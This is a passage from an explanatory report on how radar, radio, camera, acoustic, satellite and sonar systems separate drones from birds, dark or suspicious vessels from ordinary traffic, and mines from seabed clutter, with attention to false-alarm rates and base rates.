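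Mehta and colleagues compare each track with several models of motion at once, including straight flight at constant speed, constant acceleration, and turns. They measure how much the best fit shifts from one model to another. This measure was between 0.50 and 0.62 in three pigeon flights and between 0.32 and 0.45 in three drone flights.

Their best classifier was right 97% of the time on paths from GPS recordings and simulations, but only 83% on tracks from a real radar. Three quarters of the labelled radar tracks were drones, so calling every track a drone would have scored 75%. The radar tracks were also cut into five-second pieces, compared with 30 seconds for the simulated ones, and a bird may not do anything distinctive in five seconds. Tsakirakis obtained more than 95% with simulated drones and GPS tracks of real birds, but a classifier can do well on such a test by learning how simulations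 differ from GPS recordings rather than how drones differ from birds.

Gliding birds are a problem for both methods. They hold their wings still, so there is no wingbeat for the radar to detect, and they may follow a smooth path. Mehta and colleagues found that birds that manoeuvred little caused false alarms, and that drones that flew unsteadily because of the conditions were sometimes mistaken for birds. A hovering drone has almost no path to analyse. Tsakirakis describes an airport study in China that achieved an accuracy of around 85%, but in which the radar stopped tracking a drone after it had hovered for about 15 seconds.

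A drifting balloon, like the one in the El Paso incident, moves smoothly with the wind and can look like a drone on a slow, programmed route. A balloon has no rotor lines, but those of a small, distant drone aren't visible either. Comparing the track with the wind at that height should help, since only the drone can fly upwind. Neither Mehta's data nor the Birmingham tests included balloons, so their error rates do not apply to balloons. The nearest substitute is a class of metal reflectors without moving parts in the data that Mustafa and colleagues used, but that class has only 19 examples.

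### How well radar classifiers have done in tests

The best-documented results come from Birmingham, where the two staring radars overlook the city. White and colleagues collected recordings on 14 occasions, in weather from calm to strong wind and light rain. They flew two large drones and the Mini 2, and tested the classifier on pictures that each covered 5.6 seconds of a flight. The classifier was right 89.7% of the time, but labelled about 9% of the bird pictures as drones and about 12% of the drone pictures as birds.

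The classifier recognised 94% of the pictures of large drones but only 73% of those of the small Mini 2. (The paper calls these figures false-alarm rates, but they agree with its overall result only if they are the shares that the classifier recognised.) Results for large drones are therefore a poor guide to how well such a system will recognise the cheap drones people are most likely to own.

In *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification*, White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) classified birds and two small drone models whose rotor lines were not visible. They used the width of the body's line in the spectrogram, which tended to be narrower and steadier for drones than for birds. This feature alone gave an accuracy of about 83% when a single object was in view. It lost most of its usefulness when other birds were nearby, but a neural network still reached 89% on that data.

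| Study | Radar | Test data | Distance | How the data were split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Electronically scanning | 4,153 labelled tracks, for training and testing | Method meant for beyond 500 m | 80% training, 20% testing | 83% correct |
| White and colleagues, large and small drones | L-band staring | 3,632 pictures from 203 flights | Published examples at 1.4 to 2.7 km | By flight | 89.7% correct |
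| White and colleagues, small drones only | L-band staring | 957 pictures from 62 flights | Nearly all drones within 2 km | By flight | 89% correct |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 77 GHz | 119 spectrograms, for training and testing | Not given | Five-fold, by measurement | 91.6% correct without added noise |

Splitting by flight puts all the pictures from one flight into either training or testing. Otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising a flight it had already seen. Mehta and colleagues do not describe such a precaution, although they had thousands of short tracks from a limited number of flights. Even the Birmingham split does not test the classifier on unfamiliar drones, because the same drone models appear in both training and testing.

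The bird labels are also less certain than the drone labels. The researchers had flight logs for their drones, but about 97% of the birds in the larger study were passing wild birds. They selected these tracks by height and duration, then inspected the spectrograms. For the study of small drones, they kept only unambiguous examples of birds, whereas a working radar must also classify ambiguous ones. The drones were closer to the radar than many of the birds, so the network may have learned partly from echo strength.

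*The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification* (Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) reports about 90% accuracy for both birds and drones. The numbers of flights and pictures match those in White's larger study almost exactly, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper's main contribution is a closer look at birds whose identity was certain. The team flew birds of prey with GPS tags and released tagged homing pigeons over the city. A circling eagle produced a narrow line without strong micro-Doppler, but one pigeon produced faint lines on both sides of its body, perhaps from its rapid wingbeats.

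About three years later, in April 2026, Mustafa and colleagues examined what happens when the signal gets worse. They added artificial noise to recordings of six types of drone, six species of bird and the metal reflectors before calculating the spectrograms. They used five hand-designed features instead of a neural network. Several of these measure entropy, meaning here how evenly the echo's energy is spread across time or frequency. A drone's rotors concentrate the energy in regular lines, while flapping wings spread it irregularly.

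Two standard classifiers both scored 91.6% on the original recordings. When the noise was ten times as powerful as the signal, one fell to 78.3% and the other to 83.1%. Errors of up to ten degrees in the signal's phase made much less difference. Accuracy declined gradually, which is encouraging for long-range use, but the test is small. With about 95 spectrograms divided into five groups, one extra mistake lowers a group's score by about five percentage points. The researchers also caution that artificial noise does not reproduce everything that degrades a real echo, such as reflections from buildings, and that each recording contained only one object.

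Other recent work is further from use. Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, propose using mobile-network base stations as radars and distinguishing drones from birds in the echoes. They trained and tested their network on 237,600 samples, all simulated. White and colleagues had earlier found that training on simulated data can reduce accuracy. A network trained on their most realistic synthetic drones scored 86.6% on real recordings, about three points less than one trained on real drones, and less realistic synthetic data gave worse results.

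### Radio receivers

A radio-frequency receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its controller, then compares them with a library of signatures or passes them to a trained classifier. Birds and balloons without transmitters cannot set it off, but other devices that transmit in the same frequency bands, such as Wi-Fi equipment, can be mistaken for drones.

*DroneShield-AI* (2026), a preprint about open-source software, not the manufacturer DroneShield, reports a test on a public collection of recordings. The classifier missed 13 of 1,776 segments that contained a drone signal (0.7%) and raised false alarms on 14 of 384 background segments (3.6%). The reported F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 0.99 out of 1. It is so high partly because 82% of the segments contained a drone signal, a far larger share than at most sites.

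The same software was much worse at recognising the type of drone, identifying the correct one of four classes only 65% of the time. An operator should therefore put more trust in an alert that a drone is transmitting than in the model name displayed with it.

A false alarm from a radio receiver typically appears as a drone's name, perhaps with a direction, but with no matching radar track. A real drone that is behind a building or switched on in a garage looks the same. When the receiver misses a drone, nothing appears on the screen. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio detection is unsuitable for drones that fly autonomously, since they may send no signals. The lack of a radio detection is therefore weak evidence that a radar track is a bird.

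### Cameras and infrared

Camera images are the easiest evidence for people to check, but the object must cover enough pixels. The Mini 2 measures 21 centimetres from corner to corner. At one kilometre, it would span less than half a pixel in a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. With the lens zoomed in to two degrees, the drone spans about 12 pixels, but the camera covers only a small part of the sky, so it usually needs radar to direct it.

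The software looks for a drone's outline and may also follow its movement from frame to frame. It can mistake birds for drones, but *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which insects and clouds caused most of the false alarms. An insect close to the lens can look as big as a distant drone. The team that won the previous Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a competition for this kind of software, used eight views from each track to estimate the probability that the object was a drone.

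Detection scores vary widely between image collections. *Securing the Skies*, a 2025 survey, lists a type of detector that scored 0.97 on one collection, 0.68 on another and 0.50 on the Drone-vs-Bird challenge collection. These scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect and a detection counts if the software's box overlaps the real object enough. *DroneShield-AI* reports 0.88 on a fourth collection. The best score alone gives a buyer little idea of how the camera will perform at a particular site.

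Thermal infrared cameras measure heat and work at night, but they can't reliably tell drones from birds because the heat patterns of the two overlap, according to *EGD-YOLO* (2025). That paper combines ordinary and infrared video for a 2025 competition, whose data consisted of 30 videos at only 320 by 256 pixels, with added blur, noise and camera shake. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) notes that short-wave infrared cameras can detect drones by day and night.

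A false alarm from a camera appears as a box labelled "drone" around a gull or a piece of cloud, and an operator can often correct the mistake at a glance. Misses are less obvious. If the radar's height estimate is wrong, the camera points at empty sky, and the operator may conclude that nothing was there.

### Microphones

A microphone picks up the sound of the motors and rotors. In the worked example, a blade of the two-bladed rotor passes any given point 200 times a second, which produces a tone at 200 Hz and further tones at multiples of 200 Hz. Classifiers usually use the amount of sound energy in each frequency band and how it changes over time.

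Microphones need neither light nor a clear line of sight, so they can cover the area behind a building that blocks the radar. Tests by Reuter and colleagues showed that their weaknesses are background noise and short range. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in ten seconds, so an acoustic alarm alone leaves little time to respond.

*Securing the Skies* cites an earlier experiment that compared sensors on one set of recordings. The audio detector achieved an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.69 to 0.86 for an ordinary camera and 0.61 to 0.88 for a thermal one, depending on distance. However, the cameras can work at distances where a microphone picks up nothing, so these scores do not make microphones the best sensor overall.

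An acoustic false alarm usually reaches the operator as a drone alert from one listening post, often without an exact position. If the alert lasts as long as someone nearby is cutting wood, the operator can easily guess that the noise set it off.

### The price of sensitivity

At a demonstration in Bulgaria, a counter-drone system picked up a bird instead of the intended drone. The Military Police and the company Axon were presenting the system at the Slivnitsa training ground in front of the president and the prime minister. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, the explanation on site was that the equipment was set to high sensitivity, which lets it detect small objects but also makes it register birds as possible threats.

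The explanation is plausible. To detect an object with a tenth of the radar cross section at the same distance, a radar has to accept echoes a tenth as strong, and small birds return echoes in that range. A less sensitive setting might have ignored the bird, but it would also have made the system more likely to miss something like the Mini 2. Fakti does not name the sensor or any classifier, so it is unclear whether a classifier mistook the bird for a drone or the system reported everything it detected. One incident is also not enough to estimate how often this happens.

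The setting matters more when an alarm triggers an automatic response. When an object enters a protected zone, the Bulgarian system raises an alarm and calculates where to aim the jammers. Jamming has no effect on a bird but can disrupt radio users nearby. The calculation in the previous section supports keeping the first sensor sensitive and requiring a further check before anyone jams or shoots.

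### Combining the sensors

Fusion software has to match reports of the same object before it can combine them. Suppose a radar reports an object at a bearing of 40 degrees and a camera reports one at 43. If both have detected the same gull but the software treats the reports as two objects, the operator gets two false alarms instead of one. If one has detected a drone and the other a gull, and the software merges the reports, the drone may be labelled "bird". Adding sensors can therefore lead to more false alarms or more missed drones when this matching is poor.

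When the matching works, a second sensor can resolve a classification that the first left uncertain. For example, a track without visible rotor lines may be a glider-like bird or a small drone, and a camera picture can decide between them. Ahmad and colleagues recommend that the radar pass on its confidence in every possible class instead of only its final label. If it reports 55% drone and 45% bird, a clear picture of a gull should easily reverse the result. With only the label "drone", the fusion software cannot take into account how close the two classes were.

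Some systems classify each sensor's data separately and then combine the results. Nucum (2025), in *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones*, built a radar and camera system of this kind and collected recordings of quadcopters, birds and bird-like drones to test it. Bird-like drones are difficult to identify because their shape, which would normally rule out a drone, may mislead the camera. Other systems feed the measurements into one network that learns how they relate. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) does this with radar and sound, and reports that combining them improved performance outdoors.

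*Securing the Skies* lists a 2024 network that combines radar and cameras. It detected 83.7% of partly hidden objects with a precision of 93.0%, and did better than detectors that used only a camera. Its developers have not released the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Good tests of fusion are rare because all the sensors have to record the same objects at the same time. *DroneShield-AI* includes working fusion software but reports no accuracy for it, since its radio, sound and image data came from three unrelated collections. High scores for the separate sensors do not measure how often the sensors fail together or how often the software matches the wrong reports.

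Such a test should include the situation in Birmingham's recordings where birds share a track with the drone, which happens often because the radar's beams are broad. White and colleagues found that their smallest drone was not always the strongest object in the track. A camera following that track could show the operator a clear picture of a bird while the drone flew beside it.

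## Picking out suspicious vessels in ordinary traffic

Most large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through AIS, so a coast guard usually starts with more information about a ship than an airport has about a drone. The coast guard still has to work out what a vessel is and, separately, whether its behaviour is suspicious. One picture may be enough to recognise a tanker, but only a record of its movements can show that it stopped somewhere suspicious, such as above a power cable.

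### What each sensor contributes

International rules require AIS on all passenger ships, and on other ships with a gross tonnage above 300 on international voyages or above 500 on other voyages (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026, *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. Most yachts, speedboats and small fishing boats are below these limits.

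Radar on the coast or on a ship detects and continuously tracks vessels whether or not they broadcast their position, but its range ends not far beyond the horizon. Cameras show a vessel's shape and sometimes its name, but only at shorter distances and in good visibility.

Satellites cover the open sea. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses as the satellite moves along its orbit and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. Much research uses the European Sentinel-1 satellites, whose images are free and have a resolution of about 20 metres, but each satellite passes over most coastal waters only once every 12 days. Optical satellites take ordinary pictures, which are easier to interpret, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Some satellites also pick up ships' radio emissions, and *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) analyses a method for matching these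 emissions with AIS data.

Satellite images and cameras are therefore most useful for recognising what a vessel is. Judging its behaviour depends mainly on AIS and radar tracks, since a satellite image captures only one moment.

### Finding a "dark" vessel

Paltrinieri and colleagues use "dark" for ships that deliberately switch off AIS to avoid tracking. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, prefer "not publicly tracked", which covers ships missing from public AIS data for any reason. Satellites can show only that a ship is missing from the data, so an operator who sees "dark vessel" on a screen should not assume that anyone is hiding.

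The first step is to detect ships in a radar image, where a steel hull usually appears as a few bright pixels on dark water. The traditional method, called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, compares each pixel with the sea around it. Suppose the surrounding sea has an average brightness of 10 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2. Software that flags pixels more than five standard deviations above the average would have a threshold of 20 and detect a small boat with a brightness of 30. In rougher water, with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold would rise to 35 and the software would miss the same boat.

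Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues detected more than 70% of vessels 25 metres long and more than 90% of vessels at least 50 metres long. Most boats under about 15 metres don't show up.

Next, the software matches each detection to an AIS position. Suppose the satellite takes its image at 10:00, and a ship travelling at 12 knots sent AIS messages at 09:52 and 10:06. The ship covers about 370 metres a minute, so on a straight course it should be about 3 kilometres past its first reported position when the image is taken. If it turned between the messages, this estimate is wrong. The ship's position in the image can also be wrong, because a ship moving towards or away from the satellite appears displaced, often by hundreds of metres. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) lists the viewing angle, wakes and image processing as further sources of error.

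Several ships in a satellite radar image may be close enough to match the same AIS message. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) developed a method for the open ocean that uses AIS records from before and after the image to calculate the probability of each match. It works considerably better than projecting a ship's position from its speed and course. They used it to estimate that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10% in an area of the central Pacific.

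The detections left over may be dark vessels. An analyst can discard those at the known positions of wind turbines and oil platforms, then check whether the remaining ships were required to broadcast. For this check, Paltrinieri and colleagues built software that estimates a ship's length, width and type from the image, then compares them with a table of known ships to estimate its gross tonnage.

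The tonnage estimate was off by 14% on average when it used the ship's true dimensions, and by 58% when it used dimensions estimated from the researchers' satellite images. A 58% error could make a ship with a gross tonnage of 400 look like one of about 170, which would not need AIS on any voyage unless it carried passengers. The software is therefore unreliable for ships anywhere near the legal limit, though it can still pick out a large tanker that should be broadcasting.

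### Innocent reasons for a missing match

A ship may be missing from AIS data because it never had to transmit, or because nobody received its signal. Satellite reception is poor in some busy coastal waters, and governments sometimes restrict the data from receivers on land. Radio interference can also block messages. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues found many transport and energy vessels in Asia without a match in AIS data, but most were in areas of poor reception and may have been broadcasting normally.

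The detection may also be a rock, small island, pier or image artefact, all of which can look like vessels in radar images. Or the ship may have been broadcasting, but the software failed to match its message to the detection because of a timing error or because it assigned the message to a nearby ship.

Missing AIS data is also very common. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues examined coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking data. They detected about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, so roughly 30,000 were untracked. Very few of these can have been security threats, although some were fishing illegally.

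Even a small error rate in matching can produce mostly false leads. Suppose an image shows 500 ships that are broadcasting and one that has switched off its AIS. If the software fails to match 2% of the broadcasting ships, it flags 11 ships, 10 of them by mistake. *DarkVesselNet* recommends not calling an unmatched detection a dark vessel unless the matching rules are documented. A buyer should ask for those rules and for the share of broadcasting ships that the system fails to match.

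### How well satellite detectors perform

The standard public test for several years was xView3, a 2021 competition that drew more than 2,000 entrants. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes its data as 991 Sentinel-1 images with 243,018 labelled objects. The winning program had an F1 score of 0.77 for detecting objects overall, but only 0.53 within two kilometres of the shore. It scored 0.94 for distinguishing vessels from fixed structures and 0.84 for distinguishing fishing vessels from other vessels. None of the competitors had developed a method specifically for shorelines, where smugglers land and most small boats are.

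Recent results are hard to compare with these because they use different data. Paltrinieri and colleagues scored 0.86 on a public collection of sharp images (0.5 to 3 metres per pixel). On their own images, at 10 metres per pixel, the score fell to 0.80 and the average error in length rose from 8% to 18%. A buyer quoted the 0.86 score would need to know which satellite the system will use.

In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026), Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues tested vessel detection on heavily compressed versions of Sentinel-1 images from 12 busy US ports, to avoid sending and storing the full images. The classifier detected 84% of the image patches that contained a vessel, with 94% precision. Half the test patches contained a vessel, and if only 1 in 100 did, the same classifier's precision would be about 13%.

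The researchers lowered the threshold slightly, which raised detection from 79% to 84% and the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 5.8%. They describe the increase in false positives as modest. If 1 patch in 100 contained a vessel, however, precision would fall from 24% to 13%.

Another problem is that Vinge and colleagues took their labels from AIS, so a patch containing only a ship that wasn't broadcasting counts as "no vessel". Some of the 550 false positives may therefore be correct detections of the ships a dark-vessel search is meant to find. Similar labelling errors in the training data teach the classifier to ignore such ships.

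Recognising a vessel's type from these images is less reliable than detecting it. Vinge and colleagues' classifier sorted vessels into cargo ships, tankers, and a combined group of fishing, towing and diving vessels. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "cargo", and had mostly learned to separate ships longer than 100 metres from shorter ones. Paltrinieri and colleagues' classifier reached 77% when sorting vessels into fishing vessels and two kinds of cargo ship, but 69% of their examples were general cargo ships.

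Comparing two satellite images can show which ships have arrived or left. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software that runs on board a satellite and makes this comparison for ships longer than 60 metres. It treats two detections as the same ship if their positions and sizes are close enough. Precision and recall (the detection rate) exceeded 0.80 for all but one pair of images. Scores on a second set of measures were lower, especially in crowded anchorages, where a similar ship can take the place of one that has left.

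### Unusual tracks

Anomaly detection means looking for vessel tracks that differ from normal traffic. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five types of anomaly that researchers look for in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming close to another vessel, and entering a prohibited zone. Other common ones are loitering, gaps in AIS data and meetings at sea.

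Simple systems use fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when a ship spends more than an hour within 500 metres of a cable. Others learn from past traffic. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a ship's track into a few numbers and then reconstructs the track from them. It is trained on ordinary tracks, so it reconstructs those well, and a large reconstruction error means that the track is unusual.

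Whether a movement is unusual depends on the vessel. A trawler that moves slowly back and forth is probably fishing, while a container ship doing the same may have engine trouble. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found that accounting for vessel type and navigational status, such as "at anchor", improved detection considerably. Even a standard autoencoder produced more relevant alarms when each context had its own threshold.

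| Behaviour | Why it may matter | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering | Spying, preparing sabotage | Fishing, waiting for a berth, repairs |
| Unexpected course | Avoiding patrols, approaching a target | Bad weather, new orders, a rescue |
| AIS gap | Hiding a position | Poor reception, equipment failure |
| Meeting at sea | Smuggling, evading sanctions | Refuelling, transferring a pilot or crew |
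| Slowing near a cable | Dragging an anchor | Traffic, engine trouble, fishing |

As with drones, none of these behaviours proves hostile intent, and a hostile ship may show none of them until it acts. A crew planning to damage a cable can follow a normal shipping lane at normal speed until the ship reaches the cable. Anomaly detection can flag a ship for attention, but it measures how rare a behaviour is, and most rare behaviour at sea has nothing to do with an attack.

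Testing is difficult because confirmed examples are scarce. Public AIS data do not record near misses between ships, for instance, so *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) creates them by adding an invented second vessel to a real track.

### Watching undersea cables

Cables in the Baltic Sea have been a practical test for this kind of surveillance. At least 11 were damaged between October 2023 and January 2025, according to TRT World's *Why NATO is deploying on the Baltic Sea*. On Christmas Day 2024, the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, along with four telecommunications cables. The tanker Eagle S allegedly dragged its anchor along the seabed for about 60 miles (Kravets, 2025, *Cutting the Cord*).

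About a week later, the Joint Expeditionary Force, a UK-led group of ten northern European countries, activated a system called Nordic Warden. Janes, a defence publisher, dates the announcement to 5 January 2025. The system uses AI to combine AIS with other data and calculate the risk from each vessel entering one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic. Staff have registered known ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries oil in breach of sanctions, for close monitoring. If the system detects a possible risk, it tracks the vessel in real time and warns the member countries and NATO allies.

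This description comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, which gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The list of registered ships makes sense because it lets the system use a higher base rate for vessels with a suspicious history. It helps less with ships outside the shadow fleet, such as the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier that allegedly cut two cables in November 2024. Kravets writes that the ship's AIS was off, so a system relying on AIS alone could have lost track of it at the important moment.

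Sources still disagree about whether these ships caused the damage on purpose. Kravets considers it sabotage and quotes the German defence minister as saying that nobody believes the Yi Peng 3 cut cables by accident. According to TRT World, several Western intelligence officials told reporters that recent damage was most likely accidental and blamed badly maintained ships with poor crews. A Helsinki court dismissed the charges against the captain of the Eagle S for lack of jurisdiction, which leaves the question of intent open.

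Whether a captain dropped an anchor deliberately or failed to notice it dragging matters less for protecting a cable than for deciding whom to punish, because the damage is the same. At an assumed 8 knots, a ship takes six to eight hours to drag an anchor 60 miles. An early alarm about an unexplained loss of speed could give a patrol time to call the ship before it reaches the next cable, without first establishing the crew's intentions.

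Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, tested how well a classifier can pick out suspicious voyages in the Baltic. They scattered points across the navigable water and joined nearby ones wherever a straight line between them didn't cross land. The result is a map of possible routes, on which software can find the shortest path between any two points. For each voyage, they calculated how far the ship had actually sailed compared with the path on the map:

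length ratio = distance sailed / distance along the map

If a ship sails 500 kilometres and the map distance is 400, the ratio is 1.25, which may indicate a detour. The researchers also measured changes in speed and heading, as well as how long each ship spent within a set distance of a cable and its average speed there. At 12 knots, a ship crosses a strip extending 500 metres on either side of a cable in less than three minutes. They had only one position every five minutes, so they checked whether the line between successive positions crossed the strip.

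The data were 858 real cargo ship voyages between 2017 and 2019, all treated as normal, and 858 artificial anomalies. In the final test, the classifier flagged 38 of 172 normal voyages (22%) and missed 49 of 171 anomalies (29%). If 1 voyage in 1,000 were a real threat and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would raise about 220 false alarms for every threat in the traffic and miss 29% of the threats.

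The artificial anomalies also differ from the real incidents. To simulate cable anomalies, Oliva and colleagues roughly doubled the ship's speed near the cable, but a ship dragging an anchor would normally slow down. They call this a controlled stress test and say it needs checking against real anomalies. The results are useful for comparing methods, but they do not show that the classifier would have flagged the Eagle S.

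The cables themselves can serve as sensors. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses down an optical fibre, and vibrations in the water slightly change the light that scatters back. *Sea-Scan* (2026) reports that a classifier using this method detected 444 of 454 vessel crossings and raised false alarms on 9 of 454 noise recordings. Six of the ten missed vessels were more than 85 kilometres offshore, where the signal is noisier. The median error in position along the cable was 240 metres.

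The researchers then ran the classifier on 4,343 recordings with no AIS vessel, and it flagged 42. At the first test's false-alarm rate of about 2%, noise alone would have produced around 86 flags, so the 42 flags alone aren't evidence of dark vessels. Manual reviewers found tones typical of ships in the flagged recordings, which is better evidence. A flag doesn't show whose ship it was or what it was doing.

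TechRadar's *US Marines head to the Baltic Sea to help NATO mission* (2026) reports that about 48 US Marines joined NATO's Baltic Sentry operation in October 2026, adding small drones and coastal sensors to its surveillance. It also cites a Telegraph investigation that counted more than 500 incidents in which 17 Russian trawlers loitered over or followed cables linking Britain with Europe and the United States, or about 30 incidents per trawler. One slow pass over a cable is weak evidence, because fishing often looks the same, but repeatedly following cable routes is much harder to explain as fishing.

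### Small boats near a ship

A small boat approaching a warship or tanker is hard to detect and leaves little time to respond. Waves reflect radar, and a boat that rises only one metre above the water can disappear between two-metre waves. Uncrewed boats can be even lower because they don't need room for a crew.

Radar software often waits for several detections before it starts a track. If it requires three detections in five turns of the antenna, a boat that is visible on 90% of turns gets a track 99% of the time, while one that is visible on half of them gets a track 50% of the time. A patch of waves that produces a false echo on 5% of turns gets a track about 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that each turn is independent, but a wave may still be there on the next turn. If the software required fewer detections, it would track more boats in rough water, but also more waves.

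Cameras can help identify what the radar found, although glare on the water may hide a boat or look like one. The best recent public results come from the competitions described by Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. One used thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, with 381 test images containing vessels and navigational objects such as buoys. The winner's average precision was 0.83 when the software's box had to overlap the object by at least 50%, and 0.49 when averaged over that and stricter overlap requirements.

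Small objects were the main difficulty, and 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning program combined six models and took about 100 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, long enough for a speedboat at 30 knots to cover a kilometre and a half. The organisers' much simpler program processed about 32 images a second but scored only 0.31.

Another competition tested programs that divide the whole scene into water, sky and objects, using 1,203 images taken from the height of a small uncrewed vessel. Detection rates were again lowest for the smallest objects. Kiefer and colleagues break these results down by lighting, reflections and conditions such as rain and fog, but not by wave height, so a buyer cannot use the scores to predict performance in a particular sea state. The buyer would need a trial with small boats in the waves the ship is likely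 to meet.

Matching camera detections with charts and AIS can rule out some harmless objects. In a competition to match buoys in a picture with those on a chart, the winner found 69% of the buoys with a precision of 92%, so the rest would remain unexplained. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) combined AIS with an ordinary camera and found that a ready-made ship detector scored 0.80 at 50% overlap without training on ships at the site. AIS matching can't help identify harmless small boats that don't carry AIS.

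In a crowd of fishing boats, movement is often more informative than appearance. Software can calculate how close each boat will come if neither vessel changes course or speed. If r is the boat's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship, then:

time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

The dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Suppose a boat is 3,000 metres east and 400 metres north of the ship, and moves west at 15 metres a second relative to it. The boat will be closest after 3,000 / 15, or 200 seconds, at a distance of 400 metres. If it turns towards the ship, the predicted closest distance falls to nearly zero. The turn deserves attention, but a fisherman going to collect his nets may turn the same way. The crew would usually try to hail the boat before treating it as a threat.

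### False positions and jamming

AIS positions normally come from a ship's satellite-navigation receiver. Jamming can stop the receiver from working, and false navigation signals can make it calculate the wrong position. The ship may then broadcast a position many kilometres from its true one without anyone on board intending to deceive. Some crews also deliberately broadcast false positions to hide what they are doing.

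In either case, the software may find a ship in a satellite image with no matching AIS position, and an AIS position with no ship in the image. It reports the ship as dark, and the false track may set off an alarm for entering a prohibited zone. If a developer uses the same AIS data to label training images, some patches of empty water get the label "ship" and some ships get the label "no vessel". Vinge and colleagues inspected about 2,500 single-ship images for one of their collections and kept 2,010, after checking for wrong positions, mismatched sizes and other faults. Developers rarely check large, automatically labelled collections this thoroughly.

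A simple check compares a ship's change of position with its reported speed. A ship that appears to move 20 kilometres in five minutes would have to travel at about 130 knots. If it reports 12 knots throughout, its position data, its reported speed or both are wrong. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* treats such jumps as sensor faults instead of suspicious behaviour. That is a sensible first assumption, particularly if many ships in the same area jump at once, which points to jamming. If only one ship jumps, the cause could be a faulty receiver or deliberate deception.

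Oliva and colleagues deleted impossible positions when they prepared their data, which makes normal routes easier to learn. In a working system, deleting them can also remove the first sign of jamming or deception, so the software should keep the original messages and flag doubtful positions for the operator. Checking for impossible positions cannot catch a false track that moves at a believable speed, so the operator also needs a radar, camera or satellite image to confirm that a ship is there.

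## Finding mines among harmless objects on the seabed

A mine on the seabed neither moves nor transmits, so a navy has to judge it by its appearance rather than by its behaviour, as a coast guard would judge a ship. Light fades within metres in murky water and radar hardly penetrates the sea, so navies search with sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes.

*How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them*, an article in Down To Earth by the mine-detection researcher John Femiani, distinguishes moored mines, which float on a cable tied to the seabed, from bottom mines, which lie on the seabed or are partly or wholly buried in it. Modern mines of either kind can react to a ship's magnetic field or noise, and some explode only after a set number of ships have passed. Bottom mines are usually harder to classify because they lie among rocks and scrap.

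### How sonar makes an image

A side-scan sonar, carried by an underwater vehicle or a towed body a few metres above the seabed, sends pulses of sound out to both sides. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so the echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after 40 milliseconds. Each pulse adds one line to the image. Distance from the vehicle runs along the line, and brightness shows the strength of the echo. As the vehicle moves forward, the lines form a picture of the seabed. The middle of the picture is dark because it shows the open water beneath the vehicle. The sonar does not image the strip of seabed there, so a neighbouring track has to cover it.

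A mine appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow. The side facing the sonar returns a strong echo, and the mine's body keeps sound from reaching the seabed behind it. On a flat seabed, the length of the shadow is:

shadow length = h × R / (H − h)

Here h is the object's height, H is the sonar's height above the seabed, and R is the horizontal distance between them. If the sonar is 5 metres above the seabed and a mine half a metre high lies 40 metres away, the shadow is 0.5 × 40 / 4.5, or about 4.4 metres long. The shadow is often larger than the object, and its outline helps to show the object's shape. A boulder of the same height at the same distance casts a shadow of the same length, so length alone doesn't distinguish it from a mine.

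An ordinary side-scan image becomes less sharp with distance because the beam widens. A beam half a degree wide covers 0.4 metres of seabed at a distance of 50 metres and 1.3 metres at 150, which is wider than a metre-long mine. Like the radar satellites in the previous section, synthetic-aperture sonar (SAS) solves this by combining overlapping pulses from along its path, as if a much longer sonar had recorded them. *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that SAS keeps the same resolution at every distance, which has greatly improved both detection and false-alarm rates. SAS requires heavy computation and exact knowledge of how the vehicle moved between pulses.

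### From survey to neutralisation

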